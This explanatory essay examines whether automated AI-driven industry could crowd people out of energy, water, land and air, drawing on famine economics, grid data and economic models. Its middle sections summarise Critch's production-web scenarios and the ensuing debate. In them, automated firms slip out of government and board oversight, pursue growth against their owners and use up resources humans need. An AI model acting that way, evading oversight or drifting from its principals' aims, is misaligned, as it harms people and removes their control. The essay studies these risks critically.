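# How AI-driven industry competes with people for energy, water, land and air

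## What it means for industry and people to compete for a resource

Artificial intelligence today runs mainly in data centers, which are buildings full of computers with their own power supply and cooling. Data centers depend on factories that make their chips and power plants that supply their electricity. All of these facilities occupy land, many use water, and those that burn fuel release waste gases into the air. People also need electricity, water, land and clean air, so an AI industry that grew large enough could in principle leave them with less.

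People still own this industry, staff it and buy most of what it sells. In a much more automated industry, AI and robots would run mines, factories, power plants and computing with little or no human labor. These operations might form what the researcher Andrew Critch calls a production web, a network of automated companies that supply one another and need no input from outside. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of where that might lead. In the milder one, people keep a comfortable income from shares or government payments and lose only their say over where resources go. In the harsher one, which the paper calls absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, partly because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. This is conjecture based on an argument about incentives,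 with no data behind the end state. But the economic mechanism is an ordinary one, and economists have long studied its parts.

### Rival use, and four ways to lose a resource

A use is rival if it leaves less for others. The electricity that runs a chip cannot also run a refrigerator. Knowledge is not rival, since one person can use a recipe without taking it from anyone else. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009), in *Beyond Markets and States*, prefers the word "subtractability" and treats it as a matter of degree. She also classifies goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them. Food and clothing are rival and easy to withhold from anyone who does not pay. Groundwater and the atmosphere are rival too, but almost anyone can draw on them, and Ostrom classes them as common-pool resources. A utility can meter electricity and cut off a customer, so prices and contracts largely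 settle who gets it. Where nobody controls access to an aquifer, its users can deplete it without any price rising as the water runs low.

People can lose a resource to another user in four ways.

- Physical exhaustion: neighbors pump a shared well faster than the rain refills it, and it runs dry for all of them.
- Price rationing: holiday buyers bid up rents in a seaside town until the people who work in its shops have to leave, although every house is still there.
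- A rule or contract that puts someone else first: a restaurant keeps its last table for a booking and turns away a walk-in who has the money to pay.
- Pollution: a stream flows past a village as full as ever, but a tannery upstream has made it unfit to drink.

Only the dry well would show up in a figure for total supply. The remedies also differ. A cash payment might get the shop worker her flat back, but it would do nothing for the walk-in or the well. Real cases often mix the four. On the California coast, where Ostrom began her research, water producers overdrew a groundwater basin, and seawater started to seep in and threatened to spoil the remaining water.

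### Why supply response decides so much

Suppose a large new buyer enters a market. Whether anyone else suffers depends mostly on whether suppliers can produce more. Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price goes up by 1%. The elasticity of demand, taken here as a positive number, is the percentage by which existing buyers cut back. If the newcomer wants an extra share *d* of the old total, whatever it costs, then for small changes

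price rise ≈ *d* / (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand).

How much existing buyers give up depends on the supply elasticity. Suppose, for example, that the newcomer buys an amount equal to 10% of the market's previous sales, whatever the price, and that existing buyers cut their use by 0.5% for every 1% rise in price. With a supply elasticity of 2, the price rises by 4%, producers increase output by 8%, and existing buyers cut their use by 2%. With a supply elasticity of zero, the price rises by 20% and existing buyers give up the whole 10%.

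Existing buyers don't share the loss evenly either. A rich household may not notice a 20% price rise, while a poor one turns the heating off. If people can hardly cut back on a necessity, the elasticity of demand is small too, and the price has to rise further before anyone buys less. Land is the standard example of a good whose supply barely responds to price, which is why economists call it a fixed factor.

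How much supply can respond also depends on the time available. During a heat wave, an electricity system can use only existing power plants, and the shortage may last for hours, or for months if a plant breaks down. Over several years, companies can build new plants and power lines. Some losses, such as an aquifer turning salty, are effectively permanent. The slowest part of a supply chain limits how quickly supply can grow, and it may not be the obvious one. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, the physicist Marcin Marciniak (2026) points out that developers can sometimes plan or contract a large power plant faster than a high-voltage line, which needs permits, land, equipment and long construction.

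National totals can mislead because power lines are slow to build. Marciniak cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centers used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. In Ireland their share that year was 22%. In West London, where data centers cluster along the M4 motorway, the local grid had so little spare capacity from 2022 on that some housing developers were told they might wait until 2037 for a connection. Population growth and the electrification of other things also contributed to the shortage. The shortage was in local grid capacity, not Britain's electricity supply. Grid operators gave out connections in order of application rather than by price, so the housing projects had to wait behind earlier applicants.

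### Purchasing power and Sen's argument about famine

Price rationing harms the people who cannot pay, so their incomes matter as much as the supply. The classic treatment of this comes from the study of hunger. The economist Amartya Sen (1981), in *Poverty and Famines*, argued that starvation is a matter of some people not having enough food to eat, and that this can happen where there is enough food to go round. He directed attention to what he called entitlement: the goods a person can lawfully get hold of by using what he owns, including his own labor, whether he produces them, trades for them or claims them from the state. For a group that sells one thing and buys its food, Sen writes the most food each member can command as

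*F* = *q* × *p* / *p*(food),

where *q* is the amount each member can sell, *p* is its price, and *p*(food) is the price of food. For a farm laborer, *q* is days of work and *p* is the daily wage. He can go hungry because he loses work, because his wage falls, or because food becomes dearer. And food can become dearer with no fall in supply at all, if some other group grows richer and buys more of it.

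Sen's main example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about three million people by his estimate and 1.5 million by the official one. He calculated that the rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above the supply in 1941, when there was no famine. Yet the wholesale price in Calcutta rose from 13 or 14 rupees a maund (about 37 kilograms) in December 1942 to 37 rupees in August 1943. A laborer whose wage had not changed could then buy little more than a third as much rice as before.

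Sen traced the first part of the price rise to wartime spending, which the government financed largely by printing money, and the later part to a mediocre winter harvest, speculation and panic buying. Soldiers, construction workers and employees of war industries had money to spend. In Calcutta, government and employer schemes also guaranteed food to more than a million workers and their dependents, so food was allocated by priority as well as by price. The harm fell on villagers who had neither the extra income nor the guarantee. In a survey that Sen reanalyzed, 4.6% of farm laborers' families and 9.6% of fishing families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% of the families of peasants and sharecroppers, who grew rice and could eat it.

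The main factual criticism of Sen's account is that Bengal really was short of rice. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, notes that even a normal crop gave less than 2,000 kilocalories a day per adult man, so the province had very little to spare. Officials searched the countryside and then Calcutta for hoarded rice in the summer of 1943 and found almost no surplus. Prices fell after the next harvest, but by less than one would expect if merchants had been holding large hidden stocks. Ó Gráda concludes that there was a shortfall, though nobody can now measure it accurately, and that Bengal could have coped with it in peacetime. He puts most of the blame on the war cabinet in London, which declined to divert ships to carry grain. On this reading, Sen gave too little weight to priority and too much to speculation.

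Both accounts are compatible with local limits. Indian provinces had banned grain exports to one another, and in June 1943 rice that cost over 30 rupees in one Bengal market cost about 6 in Sind, on the other side of the country. Both also describe a shortage that was brief compared with the time it takes to build power lines or refill aquifers. The worst of the starvation was over within a year.

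Even if Ó Gráda is right about the rice, most of Sen's argument survives, by the reasoning in the economist S. R. Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (1993). Osmani separates the general method that Sen defended from the claim that modern famines do not come from food shortages, which many readers took to be Sen's message. The method also covers failed harvests, because they reduce entitlements: growers lose food, the people they hire lose work, and everyone who shops for food loses buying power. Osmani accepts that in a method this broad, "entitlement failure" comes close to being a definition of famine and predicts nothing by itself. The method directs the investigator to the circumstances of each group, which an average would hide.

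Automated industry could shrink Sen's fraction both by lowering people's earnings and by raising prices. Both happen in the harsher scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, where AI replaces human labor, reducing how much work people can sell and what they are paid for it, and AI systems bid up the price of land and energy. The loss of earnings could easily be the larger effect, since labor receives about 60% of national income in the United States. Much would depend on what people had besides their labor, and owners of land or of shares in the new industry might gain. Sen credits social security, rather than high average income, for rich countries' freedom from famine. Without it, he thought, unemployment as high as Britain's and America's around 1981 would have caused widespread starvation.

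### Units and terms

Power is the rate at which something uses or supplies energy, and it is measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, and it can be measured in watt-hours. A 2,000-watt kettle that runs for half an hour uses 1,000 watt-hours, or one kilowatt-hour. Electricity use by data centers is usually given in larger units. A megawatt is a million watts, a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, and a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. A data center that drew a steady 100 megawatts all year would use 0.88 terawatt-hours. According to the International Energy Agency, all data centers together used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, which is an average draw of about 47 gigawatts.

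Capacity is the most power that a plant or a grid can supply at one moment. A region can have plenty of energy over the year and still have too little capacity on its coldest evening. The wholesale price is what power producers receive on the bulk market. The retail price, which customers pay on their bills, also covers the cost of the power lines.

Water use can be measured as withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or a public supply. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. An industrial plant that takes 100 liters and returns 80 has withdrawn 100 and consumed 20. Consumption is usually the better measure of how much water other users of the same river lose over a year. Withdrawal can matter more in a dry week, or if the water comes back too warm or too dirty to use.

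### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Scenarios of automated industry set out a chain of events that readers can check for weak links, but they don't measure how likely the chain is. Economic models show more rigorously what follows from assumptions, such as that land is fixed and machines can do all work, but not whether those assumptions will come true. Measurements of what data centers use today give the size of the demand, but not who went without because of it. Finding that out requires statistical studies, which try to separate the effect of data centers on prices from that of fuel costs or the weather. Their results hold for the places and years they cover, all in an economy that people still largely run. Laws and court disputes show who has priority when there is not enough, though legislatures can change the rules. Physical estimates of the available sunlight, materials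 or cooling can put a ceiling on how far automated industry could grow, but they don't show that anyone will build that much.

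## Scenarios in which automated industry uses up what people need

People built the present economy to serve themselves, so a scenario in which it destroys what keeps them alive has to explain how that could happen without anyone deciding on it. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), a post on an online forum for AI safety researchers, tries to explain this. "Multipolar" means that many companies and governments have powerful AI and no single one is in charge.

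### The production web, step by step

The story begins with several companies selling "management assistant" software that reads a firm's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff and even settle quarrels, so firms use it to replace managers and eventually some chief executives. Any firm that doesn't adopt it falls behind its competitors, and the software spreads through nearly every industry.

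In a scenario described by Critch, highly automated firms make deals faster than others do and form a small economy by trading with one another. They sell the materials, real estate, construction and utilities needed to build and run a factory. New manufacturers join them with robots that can build almost anything, given materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies, which Critch calls the production web, now have everything they need. One of them develops software that does engineering, including improvements to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers retire on generous terms.

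At about this stage, governments lose track of the automated firms. The firms switch to purely digital currencies because banks are too slow for them, and auditors no longer have a trail of ordinary payments to follow. Regulators also have little basis for an antitrust case, because antitrust law judges companies largely by whether consumers are better off, and consumers are getting plenty of goods at very low prices.

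Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the firms serve people or only keep them quiet. By the time people agree that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The firms then no longer need to please anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. Eventually the resources that keep people alive run out or become unusable, and humanity dies out.

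Critch describes that last step in one sentence, which gives "arable land, drinking water, atmospheric oxygen" as examples of things that people need and machines can do without. In this scenario, firms use up or ruin these resources rather than outbid people for them, and no firm has a reason to stop because none depends on the supply. This is easy to imagine for topsoil but less clear for water, since chip factories need large amounts of very pure water, though they could also purify water that people could no longer drink. Whether industry could ever use up the oxygen depends on quantities that Critch does not estimate.

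### Why the cast hardly matters to Critch

Critch also tells two variations of the story, both with the same ending. In version 1b, coding assistants come first and engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In version 1c, the banks keep up, partly by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the firms spend and how society will benefit. But some countries offer looser rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the production web down, but the governments find that they could do so only through a civil war.

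Critch calls a process like this robust and agent-agnostic, and compares it to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group also arrives no matter who leads along the way. In the production web, competitive pressure keeps the process going by eliminating slower ways of producing, including human labor, no matter who automates first. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down one AI system or one company would not be enough. He also wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself, though he does not say how much of it would be tolerable.

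Critch's versions of the story differ in which jobs go first and how banks and governments fall behind, but they describe the later step, in which the firms stop serving people, in almost the same words. The retellings therefore make it more believable that automation would spread by one route or another. They don't make it any more certain that automation would lead to ruined farmland. Even the early steps assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available, as one reader of the post pointed out. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers sometimes rebel.

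Critch also wrote a fast version, 1d, which takes little more than a year. A company launches a digital currency and free software for setting up automated businesses that negotiate by email and take their commission in that currency. By day 150 these businesses have deals with almost every major company. In the second half of the year, one of the automated businesses buys control of large real estate companies and builds free solar-powered houses, at first 10,000 a day and later 100,000, while robotic farms provide free food. Then three of the businesses start covering the Earth with factories that mine materials and build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, a single factory would become more than 60 million in ten days.

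Critch takes no position on how fast this could happen, and he offers no engineering to support the rates in his story. The free houses are the more useful part of the story for judging the slow versions, because a government that wanted to intervene would have to do so while most voters were delighted with what they were getting and before anything had visibly gone wrong.

### An economy without customers

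By the end of these stories, the companies sell mostly to one another. Critch credits the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander with the name for such a network, an "ascended economy". Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want to feed their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother wants a car to take her child to soccer practice. Alexander then replaces these people one at a time, and each of the early replacements is a sound business decision. An algorithm designs the batteries, robots build them, a program runs the firm, and an automated investment fund owns it. Finally, he replaces the customer too, and the batteries power trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies.

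In Alexander's smallest example, one company makes mining robots from steel and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other and expand indefinitely, even if nobody else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander was not sure that such a loop would ever form. The first companies have to sell to people, because there is nobody else to sell to. Later companies can sell to those companies, and so on, but every chain of orders should lead back to a person who wants something. Ownership should also lead back to people, however many funds stand in between. A rich person could pay to set up the steel and robot loop but would have no obvious reason to. The loop could still form by accident. If a hundred firms stand between a mine and the final customer, and each slightly misreads what the next one wants, the mine's output could end up far from anything a customer would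 have asked for. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that reacted to each other until a book on fly genetics was priced at more than $20 million, although nobody had to buy it and the error used up no raw materials.

Alexander did not expect an ascended economy, because he thought AI would probably become superintelligent in a laboratory before anyone could build a whole economy around it.

### The machine economy and the human economy

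In October 2024 Critch gave a different answer to Alexander's question of who would want such a thing. He divided industry into a machine economy and a human economy, and he expects the first to flourish and the second to languish. The machine economy consists of the industries needed, at some scale, to make and maintain machines: mining, materials, real estate, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy consists of industries that serve people and not machines, such as health care, agriculture, education, entertainment and care for the environment.

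Power companies and builders provide some of what people need most, but they could do very well working for automated industry while serving fewer and fewer homes. Farming belongs to the human economy and takes far more land and water than hospitals or schools do, so it is where the human and machine economies would compete most directly for space.

Critch's new explanation is that some people will accept the outcome, an attitude he calls successionism, meaning a willingness to see machines replace humanity within our lifetimes. He includes people who care only about their own goals, think humanity deserves to disappear, or regard AI systems as humanity's children. He guessed from conversations with hundreds of colleagues that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel this way. If he is right, making AI obedient would not solve the problem, because it would obey these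 people too. But his estimate is informal, and he did not show that such a small minority could steer the world's industry. One reader replied that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's money and political power.

In the same post, he estimated about a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level ability and all die as a result. He put another 50% on extinction through the gradual handover of industry. The two do not overlap, so they add up to an 85% chance that humanity dies out by about 2050. If people survived the first danger, he thought the second had about a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of killing them. He expected most such outcomes to become unavoidable between 2030 and 2040. In 2021 he had estimated at least a 10% chance that humanity would die out this century through countries or cultures gradually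 giving up control of their technology.

Critch presented his estimates as personal judgments, and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) pointed out that no scientific method exists for calculating such odds. His 50% figure covers pollution, resource depletion and war together, with no separate figure for each. A commenter doubted that depletion would often be the cause of death, because technology good enough to run an economy without people would also provide much quicker ways to kill everybody, by accident or on purpose. Critch agreed for extinctions completed within the next ten years but kept his estimate for the longer period.

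Critch proposes strengthening the human economy while people still can. Large, profitable companies in health care, farming and education would have a commercial interest in keeping people alive and well, and they would lobby for laws that protect them. Critch describes this as regulatory capture by humanity, acting as a special interest group. He also favors laws that require human involvement in industry. He has a business interest in this approach, having co-founded a company that helps patients research their conditions.

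When a reader asked how people without economic, political or military power could keep control of regulators they had captured, Critch replied that, almost by definition, people must keep some such power to survive. Health care appealed to him because people are its final customers and so still have influence over it. That influence depends on someone paying for the treatment, and wages are among the first things people lose in these scenarios. Another commenter asked whether automated industries might take all the resources and leave the human ones with none. Even a thriving hospital business needs electricity, water and a site. Lobbying would protect it only if it won a guaranteed share of these, or enough money to keep buying them.

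### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar decline that could happen without successionists. In their milder version, relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Markets become too fast for people to take part in and too complex for them to regulate.

In the harsher version, absolute disempowerment, people lose wages while land and energy become more expensive, which shrinks Sen's fraction until they cannot meet basic needs. Companies also lose their reason to produce for people who have little money, so the supply chains for food, housing and medicine can decay even where the land and water remain. That decay would be harder to reverse with a cash payment, because the farms and warehouses would already have closed.

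A loss of relative standing does not by itself cause absolute hardship. A pensioner whose income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold loses nearly all her relative standing, but she goes short of necessities only if their prices more than double. Bread and clothing may well become cheaper, since machines can make more of them. Whether she can still afford a place to live depends on how strongly richer buyers compete for the same land.

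Kulveit and colleagues go further and suggest that disempowerment could end in extinction, because it would be global and permanent and because people need substantial resources to flourish. They also hold that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Co-author David Duvenaud defended the same position in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Critics have attacked this claim hardest, and the production web also depends on it.

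### The argument and its critics

Stripped of its characters, the case for extinction or absolute disempowerment through automated industry has roughly these premises.

1. AI and robots become able to do all the work in the industries that build and run machines, at lower cost than people.
2. Competition pushes companies to automate, and to give up human oversight where it slows them down.
3. The automated companies can supply one another, so they can carry on without human workers or customers.
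4. They put their resources into further growth even where this harms people, including their own shareholders.
5. The growth uses up, spoils or prices out of reach the land, water, air or energy that people need.
6. Owners, voters and governments fail to stop it in time.

The argument requires all six premises to be true. If a reader gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is 26%. At 50% each, it is below 2%. The stories show that the premises are consistent with one another, but they don't help the reader estimate how likely each one is.

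Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, questioned the story in the comments under the 2021 post. He accepted much of the early part, agreeing that a company that served its shareholders perfectly would also automate, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. But he could not find the point at which such a company would turn its resources against its shareholders. Businesses produce things so that somebody can use the proceeds, and Critch had not explained how production would become an end in itself if every machine involved aimed to benefit the owners. If food and oxygen were running short, Christiano would expect the machines to put as much effort into securing them as they did into building factories. An automated chief executive could also explain the situation to the board.

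Critch answered that the board would have given up its conversations with the automated chief executive. At first the chief executive checks regularly with the board that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board accepts this for speed. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may prevent one. Critch calls this a bargaining failure. Each company does roughly what its own board asked for, but all the boards dislike the result.

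Critch also objected to Christiano's treating alignment, the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it, as something a system either has or lacks. Critch thinks it is a matter of degree and warned that small shortfalls compound, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is right, but it describes a case where errors accumulate and nobody corrects them, and shareholders who were going hungry would have a strong reason to correct them.

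Christiano was not persuaded. To him, a system that keeps its owners content with each decision while it drifts away from what they really want is a textbook case of misaligned AI. He said the same of a system that takes people's property and won't give it back when they ask. To that extent the two men disagreed about a word. They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by staying loyal to people, and here Christiano offered a calculation. Suppose that investors on average save 99% of their income and one owner saves only 95%, spending the rest on living well. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, Christiano reckoned, the owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. If everyone earns the same return, the loss is smaller than he thought:

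10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900, and 6,900 / 10,000 = 0.69.

The owner's share of total wealth falls by 31%, but she becomes 6,900 times richer. She can buy plenty of anything industry can make more of. Land prices might rise as fast as total wealth, in which case she could afford 31% less land, a real loss that would still leave her far from destitute.

Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years of a race, when a country or company that cares slightly less about people may pull slightly ahead and its rivals may copy its methods. He added that groups with one simple aim, such as growth, may cooperate more easily than groups that want many different things. Christiano asked for an example, questioning why American and Chinese makers of the same product would help each other when a firm that gave away its know-how would lose out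 to one that sold it. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. Ordinary profit-seeking companies would do that too, so the example does not show why growth-seekers would cooperate more easily. The two agreed that people need to get better at aligning AI and at cooperating on it.

Another commenter, the researcher Carl Shulman, asked whether governments would let it happen. He argued that the United States, its allies and China account for a large part of the world economy and have legal authority over the leading AI companies. These governments regulate companies for much less serious reasons than human extinction, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn the leaders in time, and a deal would be feasible because few governments would be involved. Shulman thought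 the United States and China might still wreck the world by knowingly taking huge risks, but probably wouldn't.

The same reply applies to Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* develops it. The essay argues that the most convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in power. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. The essay also calls for concrete cases, including how strong the incentive would be to stop producing food or to pollute heavily, and whether it would outweigh powerful people's interest in staying alive. Its rough guess is that a scenario in which technical alignment is solved but everyone is disempowered is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

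For most people, an extreme concentration of power may not be much of an improvement. A company that is perfectly loyal to its shareholders owes nothing to people who own no shares. If a few thousand owners kept good farmland and clean water for themselves, humanity would survive and Christiano's question about shareholders would be answered, but everyone else could still go short of food and water. Absolute disempowerment of a majority therefore requires a weaker version of premise 4 than extinction does, because the owners can remain unharmed. What happens to everyone else then depends largely on who owns property and whether governments tax and redistribute the income from it.

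The disputes have mostly been about whether companies would pursue growth against their owners' interests and whether governments would let them. Hardly anyone in these exchanges tried to estimate how much land, water or air an automated industry would use, although the scenarios rely on that resource use to explain why people who lost control of industry would also lose their food.

Christiano's and Shulman's 2021 objections also depended on AI doing what its owners want. Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He was not talking about farmland or water, but if AI systems are badly misaligned, his strongest objection to the production web no longer applies,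 because the companies those systems run might well pursue growth for its own sake.

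## Economic models of people and machines sharing scarce land and energy

Economists have modeled what happens to wages and land prices if machines can do any job, a question mostly missing from the debate over the production web. The danger in their models is price rationing, in which scarce resources go to whoever can pay the most. This could end in absolute disempowerment for people who own little.

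### Wages when machines can do any job

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) begin with a model in which a machine worker can replace a human one in every task. Firms combine capital, such as buildings and tools, with labor, which is the total number of human and machine workers. Competition sets the wage equal to what one more worker adds to output.

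At first the amount of capital stays the same, so each extra machine worker lowers everyone's wage. The new machine's wage equals what it adds to output, so the owners of capital gain exactly what the existing workers lose in wages.

Given time, firms can also build more capital. Observation 2 in the paper covers an economy that can produce both capital and labor cheaply enough to keep growing without further inventions, just by building more of both. If capital grows in step with the combined workforce of people and machines, each worker has as much equipment as before, and the wage need not change. People's wages shrink towards zero as a share of total income because machines do a growing share of the work, but people are no poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz add that this is tolerable only if workers care about their absolute income and not their rank. Wages may also dip along the way, since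 capital can take decades to catch up after a large labor-saving change.

Observation 3 adds a fixed factor, such as land. New factories and machine workers need sites. As their number grows, each worker has less land to work with and adds less to output, so real wages fall. Scarce land eventually limits growth too, and landowners collect the gains as scarcity rent.

### A worked example

Suppose that output is the square root of land times labor. With 100 units of land and 100 human workers, output is √(100 × 100) = 100. With this formula, workers and landowners each receive half of output in a competitive market. Now add 300 machine workers, each as productive as a person.

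| | 100 people | 100 people and 300 machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 200 |
| Wage | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Rent per unit of land | 0.5 | 1 |
| Land that one wage can rent | 1 unit | 0.25 units |
| Income of a worker who owns one unit of land | 1 | 1.25 |

Output doubles to 200, but a worker without land can buy only half as many goods as before and rent only a quarter as much land. A worker who owns one unit of land is 25% better off. Of the new output, workers receive 25 in wages, machine owners receive 75, and landowners receive 100.

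With 9,900 machine workers, the wage is 0.05 and the rent is 5. The landless worker lives on 0.05, while her neighbor, who receives both the wage and the rent, lives on 5.05, or 101 times as much.

Better technology can restore the wage measured in goods. If an invention doubled what the same land and labor could produce, the wage in the table would return from 0.25 to 0.5. But the rent would also double, from 1 to 2, so a wage would still rent only a quarter of a unit of land.

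The square root greatly exaggerates the importance of land, because it gives landowners half of all income. Natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, according to an estimate by Trammell and Patel that Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. To match that, the formula can be changed to

output = land^0.05 × labor^0.95.

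With a small land share, four times as much labor lowers the wage by only 7%, so workers can still buy almost as much in the shops. But the rent rises 3.7-fold, so the amount of land that a wage can rent falls by three quarters, as it would with a larger land share.

Landowners' share of income may not stay small either. If industry finds it hard to make do with less land, Korinek and Stiglitz expect that share to rise as everything else becomes plentiful. Inventors would then have a strong incentive to find ways of using less land, and how fast they found them would determine how fast the economy grew.

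Workers need land to live on, so they can also lose when industry needs none. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a city in which wages buy as many manufactured goods as before, but people who live on rents grow richer and take the homes near the center. Workers move to the outskirts and spend more of their day commuting.

### What compensation would cost

A tax on land rent does not reduce the amount of land, so it can raise money without discouraging production. This leads to Observation 4, that the government can compensate workers replaced by machines and still leave landowners better off, as long as it can tax such rents.

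In the example, if all 100 workers are landless, restoring their old wage in goods takes 0.25 each, or 25 in total. Landowners' income has gone up by 50, so they can pay this and still gain 25. Everyone is then at least as well off as before, measured in goods.

Enabling the workers to rent as much land as before would cost much more. Each worker could once rent one unit of land, which now costs 1, so each needs another 0.75. The total is 75. Landowners could pay that out of their rent of 100, but they would have 25 left, half of what they had before the machines came.

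Real households fall in between. A household that used to spend a third of its wage on land would need about 0.67 to buy the same things as before. If every household were like that, the total bill would be about 42, which is still less than the landowners' gain. These figures assume that the new prices don't change. If workers spent the money on bigger gardens, industry would have less land and rents would rise further.

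Korinek and Stiglitz claim only that a government could arrange such a transfer. They expect innovators who have grown rich to use their political influence against redistribution, and they think the rich will have less reason to pay for other people's education once machines are smart enough.

### People and machines as two populations

In the closing section of their paper, Korinek and Stiglitz discuss machines that nobody owns and that use resources for their own purposes. Korinek (2018) develops this idea in a set of conference slides, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*. He treats both people and machines as populations that absorb resources, supply labor and grow or shrink according to how much they absorb, whereas economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as equipment. The title refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that a growing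 population presses against a limited food supply.

Suppose that a person needs 1 unit of output per period to live and raise a replacement, and a machine worker needs 0.25 for power, repairs and its own replacement. Before the machines arrive, 100 people own all the land and produce exactly the 100 units they need. A machine worker is worth having if it adds more to output than it needs for upkeep. The first one adds almost 0.5, so people who own everything keep adding machines until the last one adds only 0.25. The human population grows to 133, the number of machines reaches 267, and output rises to 200. The machines receive only their upkeep, and people get their wages plus all the rent. Korinek notes that one could describe such machines as people's property or as free but penniless.

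If the machines own the land instead, they multiply to 1,600 and produce 400 units, all of which goes to their own upkeep. The wage falls to 0.125, an eighth of what a person needs, and no people are left. The technology is the same in both cases, and only the ownership of land differs.

Korinek argues that an economy without people would work perfectly well. He calls it a fallacy that people are needed to provide demand for goods, and he repeated in a later talk, *The economics of transformative AI*, that the economy can run without them. This answers part of Scott Alexander's puzzle about who would buy the output of an economy with no human customers. It does not explain how machines would come to own land.

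If machines keep becoming more productive, Korinek finds that both the human wage and the human population fall towards zero, with three exceptions:

- Machines own nothing, so people receive all the rent.
- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that go into the things people consume.
- Machines need at least one thing that only human labor can help to make.

If automated industry needed only silicon and empty desert, it could expand a great deal without making farmland more expensive. Measurements of the resources industry uses can therefore help show how much it competes with people. In Korinek's model, the scarce resource can represent either land or energy, but land fits better because the supply of energy is fixed only in the short run or at some distant physical limit.

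Korinek and Stiglitz expect the change to look harmless at first, because machines mostly need materials that people hardly use directly, and people benefit from cheap goods. They expect competition for land and energy to come later. Even then, the human population might decline without starvation, because many people would decide they could not afford the space and education they wanted for their children.

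All this assumes that people cannot make the machines work for them. Korinek and Stiglitz think people could enforce their ownership of machines about as intelligent as humans, for instance by threatening to switch them off. They compare people trying to own much more intelligent machines to a two-year-old trying to assert property rights over adults.

### Whether rents would rise

Rent rises in these models because every machine worker needs land. In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) studies an economy where machine workers need no land and asks whether cheap goods alone would make land more expensive.

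People in Song's economy buy a quantity *X* of an automated good at price *q*, which falls as automation improves. They also rent a fixed amount *S* of something like well-placed land at price *p*, and consume an amount *Z* of an ordinary good whose price is always 1. The economy has a fixed stock *M* of the ordinary good, some of which is used to make the automated one.

The derivation takes three steps. Song assumes that people split whatever they don't spend on the automated good between land and the ordinary good in a fixed ratio, β to γ. Adding up over everyone gives

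*pS* = (β/γ) × *Z*.

Competition drives the price of the automated good down to its cost, so the amount of the ordinary good used up in making it equals what people spend on it, *qX*. What is left to consume is

*Z* = *M* − *qX*.

Putting the two together gives total rent:

*pS* = (β/γ) × (*M* − *qX*).

Everything on the right is constant except *qX*. Rent therefore rises with automation only if total spending on the automated good falls.

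Suppose that *M* is 100, β and γ are equal, and people spend 40 on the automated good, so total rent is 60. Automation then halves the good's price. If people buy 50% more of it, their spending on it drops to 30 and rent rises to 70. If they buy three times as much, their spending on it rises to 60 despite the lower price, and rent falls to 40.

Song's argument is a good answer to the claim that cheap goods must always drive up the price of land, but it does little to answer Observation 3. In Song's main model, land is something people enjoy, like a view or a short commute, and factories and data centers don't use it. The identity therefore cannot show how much automated industry would bid for land. Song also gives little attention to wages, which are what workers lose in Korinek and Stiglitz's account.

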